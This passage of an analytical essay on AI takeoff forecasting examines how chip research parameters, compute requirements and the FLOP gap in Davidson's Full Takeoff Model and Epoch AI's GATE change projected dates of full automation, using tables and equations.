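| Fishing-out exponent, φ, of 0.0269 | 14-fold | 2 months earlier |
| GATE's default ceiling and damping | 9.5-fold | 3 months later |
| Starting growth of 40% a year | 33-fold | 10 months earlier |
| Starting growth of 22% a year | 8-fold | 5 months later |
| Tenfold research spending, λ = 0.14 | 28-fold | 9 months earlier |
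| The same, with a four-year delay | 20-fold | 5 months earlier |
| Tenfold research spending, λ = 0.4 | 250-fold | 2.6 years earlier |
| The same, with a four-year delay | 82-fold | 1.7 years earlier |

With GATE's λ of 0.14, an extra $9 trillion of chip research over a decade brings full automation forward by only nine months. These figures also assume that companies do all their computing on the newest chips. Since companies replace their chips gradually, the automation date would move somewhat less.

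Using a research equation instead of a fixed trend changes the automation date little if research spending stays constant, but a lot if spending surges and λ is high. A forecaster who expects neither a surge nor a high λ can extrapolate the old trend and be wrong by only a few months.

The ceiling on hardware efficiency, H-max, matters even less. Raising it across GATE's full range, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP per year per dollar, shortens a ten-year forecast by about three months and a twenty-year forecast by about nine months. The exception is again a surge in research. If one triples the underlying growth rate of hardware efficiency, the same change shortens a twenty-year forecast by about three and a half years.

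### How much computation full automation needs

The uncertainty about how much compute full automation requires is much larger. The median requirement is 10^36 FLOP in Davidson's main simulations and 10^31 in his aggressive ones, and thoughtful people have defended both. At two years per order of magnitude, that difference moves the automation date by ten years, a larger shift than any in the table.

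*GATE* uses two numbers to turn effective compute into automation. T is the full-automation requirement, and Δ is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude between the start of new automation and its completion. Automation starts at T / 10^Δ. Between that point and T, the share of tasks that AI can do is:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C_start) / Δ

C is effective training compute, C_start is T / 10^Δ, and f₀ is the share of tasks AI can do at the start of the simulation. Epoch AI chooses f₀ so that the share of world output initially spent on computation in the model matches the real share.

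With a gap of four orders of magnitude and a small f₀, AI takes on another 25 percent of tasks each time effective compute rises tenfold. At Davidson's average speed, AI takes on about 12 percent of tasks a year, and better chips account for 3 percentage points of that. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, better chips account for 1.5 points a year.

Davidson finds that, for a fixed requirement, a wider gap lengthens the period of partial automation but brings full automation closer. If T is 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, new automation starts at 10^32 FLOP. If the gap is six, it starts at 10^30, so AI begins raising incomes and helping with research much earlier. A parameter that "speeds up takeoff" therefore doesn't necessarily make the final date earlier.

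The base year for software matters when people copy a requirement from one model to another. At the pace of software progress reported in *GATE*, the five years between Davidson's base year and GATE's amount to between 1.1 and 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson's 10^36 would then become between 10^34 and 10^35 in GATE, and a user who forgot to convert it would delay full automation by two to four years. The Full Takeoff Model's website is itself inconsistent about the base year. Its results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, describes the 10^36 as using 2022 algorithms, which at the same rates changes the automation date by one to one and a half years.

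A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when the finished system runs. *GATE* multiplies training compute by the factor increase in computation per task, raised to the power 1/m, where m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a system trained on 10^30 FLOP that can use 100 times as much computation on a hard task counts as one trained on 10^31. That adjustment equals two years of progress at Davidson's average speed. He estimates that adding this trade-off to his model brings full automation forward by about five years in the best-guess case.

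### What the published simulations found

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with randomly chosen parameters, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each parameter had a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. The table gives the year when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

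| Share of simulations | Main version | Aggressive requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20% by | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50% by | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80% by | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% by | 2100 or later | 2055 |

These forecasts are from 2023, and Davidson has seen several years of faster progress since then, but they are still useful for comparing assumptions within the model. The model's website gives a median of 2045 instead of 2043, probably because it describes a different set of runs. In the main version, the dates by which 20 and 80 percent of the simulations reach full automation are 37 years apart, while most of the hardware changes in the earlier table move the automation date by less than one year.

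Davidson also varied one parameter at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and ranked the effects. The full-automation requirement came first, the gap second, the penalty for adding researchers in parallel third and the returns to software research fourth. The returns to hardware research were not among the seven most important parameters he listed. However, he ranked effects on the time between 20 and 100 percent automation, so the ranking does not directly show which parameters matter most for the final date. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

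The third-ranked parallel-research penalty is the Full Takeoff Model's version of λ, but it applies to software research as well as hardware research. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays automation by five years, but part of that delay comes from slower software progress. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* tried the same change with his own preferred settings and found a delay of three years. The reviewer replied that the delay is even longer with conservative settings.

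The same review estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI back by about 20 months, the time another company would need to catch up with TSMC's technology. Neither model includes this risk to chip progress. The delay is more than twice the effect of multiplying research spending by ten with GATE's λ.

David Schneider-Joseph, who answered Davidson's *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, considers the gap probably the most important input to the model. He thinks Davidson may have underestimated it, because some of the evidence compares easy and hard versions of the same task. For example, the extra computation AI needed to go from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence of how much more it needs for the hardest jobs in the economy than for the easiest.

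Epoch AI lets anyone run GATE in an online sandbox, but it does not appear to have published a table of automation dates for different values of λ, φ or H-max. The conversions above are a rough substitute because they leave out GATE's feedback from automation to income and from income to investment, which could make small early differences grow.

### Fast chips at the end

The Full Takeoff Model calculates chip progress from research, yet for most of the forecast its results look much like a fixed trend. Davidson reports the median doubling time of FLOP per dollar at several points before full automation:

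| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years |

Until about five years before full automation, chips improve slightly more slowly than the 2.5-year doubling in Cotra's forecast. They then improve extremely quickly because AI does most of the research. By that stage software is doubling even faster, about every two and a half months in the final year, so full automation would arrive soon even if chips stayed on the old trend. Removing the late burst of chip progress might delay it by about a year.

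The burst is hard to believe. FLOP per dollar can't double every four months if a wafer takes three months to pass through a factory and a new design takes another year or more. Davidson's model includes a delay between research and production, but in his median result, chips still improve about tenfold a year just before full automation.

Davidson estimates that AI's help with software, hardware and economic growth together brings full automation about six years earlier than in Cotra's forecast. The share due to hardware research must be smaller, since it is only one of these effects. His published simulations do not separate them, but a simple way to measure that share would be to run the model with and without automated hardware research.

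### Forecasts since 2025

More recent forecasts mostly return to a fixed trend for chips. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's forecast, uses Epoch AI's measurements of growth in the inputs to AI. Each year, developers spent about 2.5 times as much on training, hardware became 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. The update puts total growth in effective compute at around 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold at the start of the original model.

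The update also lowers the full-automation requirement. It assumes that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and works upwards from there to a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. The 2.5 percent is a judgement, which the update itself says is hard to base on data. Starting from a date of 2040, the changes have these effects:

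| Change to the Full Takeoff Model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in spending, hardware and software | 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | 2028 |

Chip progress has little to do with either change. An improvement of 35 to 60 percent a year is 0.13 to 0.20 orders of magnitude, while 12-fold growth in effective compute is 1.08. Hardware therefore provides between an eighth and a fifth of the total, compared with a quarter in the calculation at the start of this section. (The original model's best-guess date is also less precise than it looks. Davidson's summary gives 2044 for the same requirement and gap, possibly without the trade-off between training and thinking time.)

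For its detailed scenarios, the update uses spreadsheets to extend the trends instead of running the full model. It slows the growth of physical compute from 2025 onwards because, if the old trend continued, training runs would each cost hundreds of billions of dollars by around 2030. The spreadsheets leave out the model's feedback from AI to chip research, and the update adds back a speed-up from AI only for algorithms.

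The new model that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in December 2025 also concentrates on software. It takes projected growth in the supply of compute as an input and simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The projection already includes any progress in chips, so more money for chip research, or AI that designs better chips, would not change the model's automation date.

This simplification is reasonable for short forecasts. If new chip research takes about four years to reach customers, a surge that began in 2025 could hardly affect a forecast for 2028. The simplification is harder to defend for the later dates that the same models allow. In the update's conservative scenario, full automation happens in 2035, which leaves time for the results of such a surge to reach customers.

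In the updated model, FLOP per dollar again rises sharply, by about four orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, which would close the whole gap between today's chips and the 16-bit ceiling of 10^22. According to the update, about three quarters of the growth in AI capabilities during those two years comes after full automation. Hardware research in this model therefore affects what happens after full automation much more than it affects the date.

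### Whether software depends on hardware

Both the conversion rate and the models treat software efficiency as a simple multiplier, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient on a few chips is also twice as efficient on many. Real algorithms often gain more when they run with more computation, in which case better chips would be worth more than the calculation suggests.

Schneider-Joseph gives the example of language models, where developers replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Using published measurements of how both improve with scale, he calculates that to match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18. Each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute is therefore equivalent to a 15-fold increase in an LSTM's. Between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of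 about 150, and a model that uses a fixed multiplier leaves out this growth.

One more change of this kind would raise the contribution of better chips from 0.12 to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, measured in today's terms. Three such changes would raise it to almost 0.20. The contribution of extra spending would rise in the same proportion, so full automation would come sooner, but hardware's importance relative to spending would stay the same.

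The evidence from chess is more ambiguous. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a comparison between Fritz, a chess program from 1998, and the 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish needed about a hundredth of the computation to match Fritz when Fritz searched 100,000 positions, and about a five-hundredth when Fritz searched 10 million. By that measure, faster computers made the new software five times more valuable. But with more computation, the difference in playing strength fell from about 1,000 Elo points to about 800, which suggests the opposite.

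Davidson concludes that software progress probably depends to some extent on growing hardware. If so, a halt in chip progress would also slow software progress, and the crossing would take longer than 10.5 years. The effect depends on total computation, though, so companies could avoid part of the slowdown by buying more chips.

### When chip progress matters more

Chip progress matters more when full automation is far away. If effective compute still has to grow by ten orders of magnitude instead of four, getting there takes 20 years at Davidson's average speed, 26 years with no chip progress, and 16 years if chips improve twice as fast. A longer forecast also gives new research time to reach the market and the effects of small differences in φ time to add up.

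The assumption about hardware gains matters most when spending can no longer grow quickly. The next table compares four situations, each with a distance of four orders of magnitude. In the last two, spending on the largest training run grows only 3 percent a year, the assumed growth rate of the world economy.

| Growth of spending and software | No chip progress | Chips improve 27.5% a year | Chips improve 55% a year |
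|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's average speed | 10.5 years | 8 years | 6.5 years |
| Recent speed, 12-fold a year in total | 4.2 years | 3.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Slow spending, software tripling each year | 8.2 years | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Slow spending, software growing 31% a year | 27 years | 15 years | 10 years |

Stopping chip progress altogether delays the crossing by only about five months at the recent speed, but by 12 years in the last row. The 31 percent is Davidson's 2023 forecast for software progress after investors recognise AI's potential, and recent progress has been much faster. But companies can't increase spending 2.5-fold each year for very long, and if software progress slowed as well, chips would provide almost half of the remaining growth.

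Chip research might also slow down in this situation, because if AI companies stopped buying more hardware, chipmakers would have less revenue to spend on research and less reason to expect a return. A forecast that cuts the growth of chip purchases but leaves chips improving at 27.5 percent a year may therefore be too optimistic. With GATE's small λ, the error would be minor for a decade, because halving the research budget lowers the growth rate of hardware efficiency only from 27.5 to 25 percent.

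A surge in research with a high λ is the remaining case in which chip assumptions move the date by years. It matters most for forecasts of ten years or more, and it depends on λ, which nobody has measured for chips.

### Changing several constants together

Anyone who changes λ or φ in GATE also has to recalculate θ, or the model will start from the wrong growth rate. With the default starting values, the right θ is:

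θ = 0.275 × 10^(18φ − 11λ)

The next table shows what happens when a user leaves θ at its default of 0.192.

| λ | φ | Starting growth with θ = 0.192 | θ needed for 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.0769 | 27.5% a year | 0.192 |
| 0.15 | 0.0769 | 35% a year | 0.149 |
| 0.14 | 0.0869 | 18% a year | 0.291 |
| 0.40 | 0.0769 | 19,900% a year | 0.00027 |

Suppose research spending stays constant for ten years and a user raises λ from 0.14 to 0.15. If the user leaves θ unchanged, full automation appears to arrive about seven months earlier. This shift is entirely an error, because the model now starts with chips improving faster than they really do. With the correct θ, the date does not move, since λ has no effect when spending is constant.

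The Full Takeoff Model needs a similar adjustment, since a lower λ requires a higher exponent on accumulated research. In a forecast with steady growth, λ then cancels out:

future growth of FLOP per dollar = future growth of research × (past growth of FLOP per dollar / past growth of research)

Davidson's summary rounds the ratio in brackets to 5, so research growing at 17 percent a year gives 85 percent whether λ is 1 or 0.1. Lowering λ still reduces the benefit of a sudden surge in research, and a test of λ should measure that effect.

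Schneider-Joseph's broader criticism is that changing one parameter at a time can be misleading even when the model still fits the present. He suggests averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the others, and testing pairs of parameters together. In the chip equation, for example, if research spending grows by 5 percent a year, raising λ from 0.14 to 0.4 with a corrected θ brings a date ten years away forward by less than two months. If spending is ten times as high throughout the decade, the same change brings the date forward by almost two years. A table that varied only λ, with spending growing as usual, would make λ look unimportant.

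The Monte Carlo runs correct for some of these problems. Davidson and Epoch AI linked related parameters, so simulations with fast growth in software spending usually have fast growth in hardware spending too. They also redrew the parameters, apart from the full-automation requirement, whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, because a wide gap with a low requirement would imply that partial automation had already begun.
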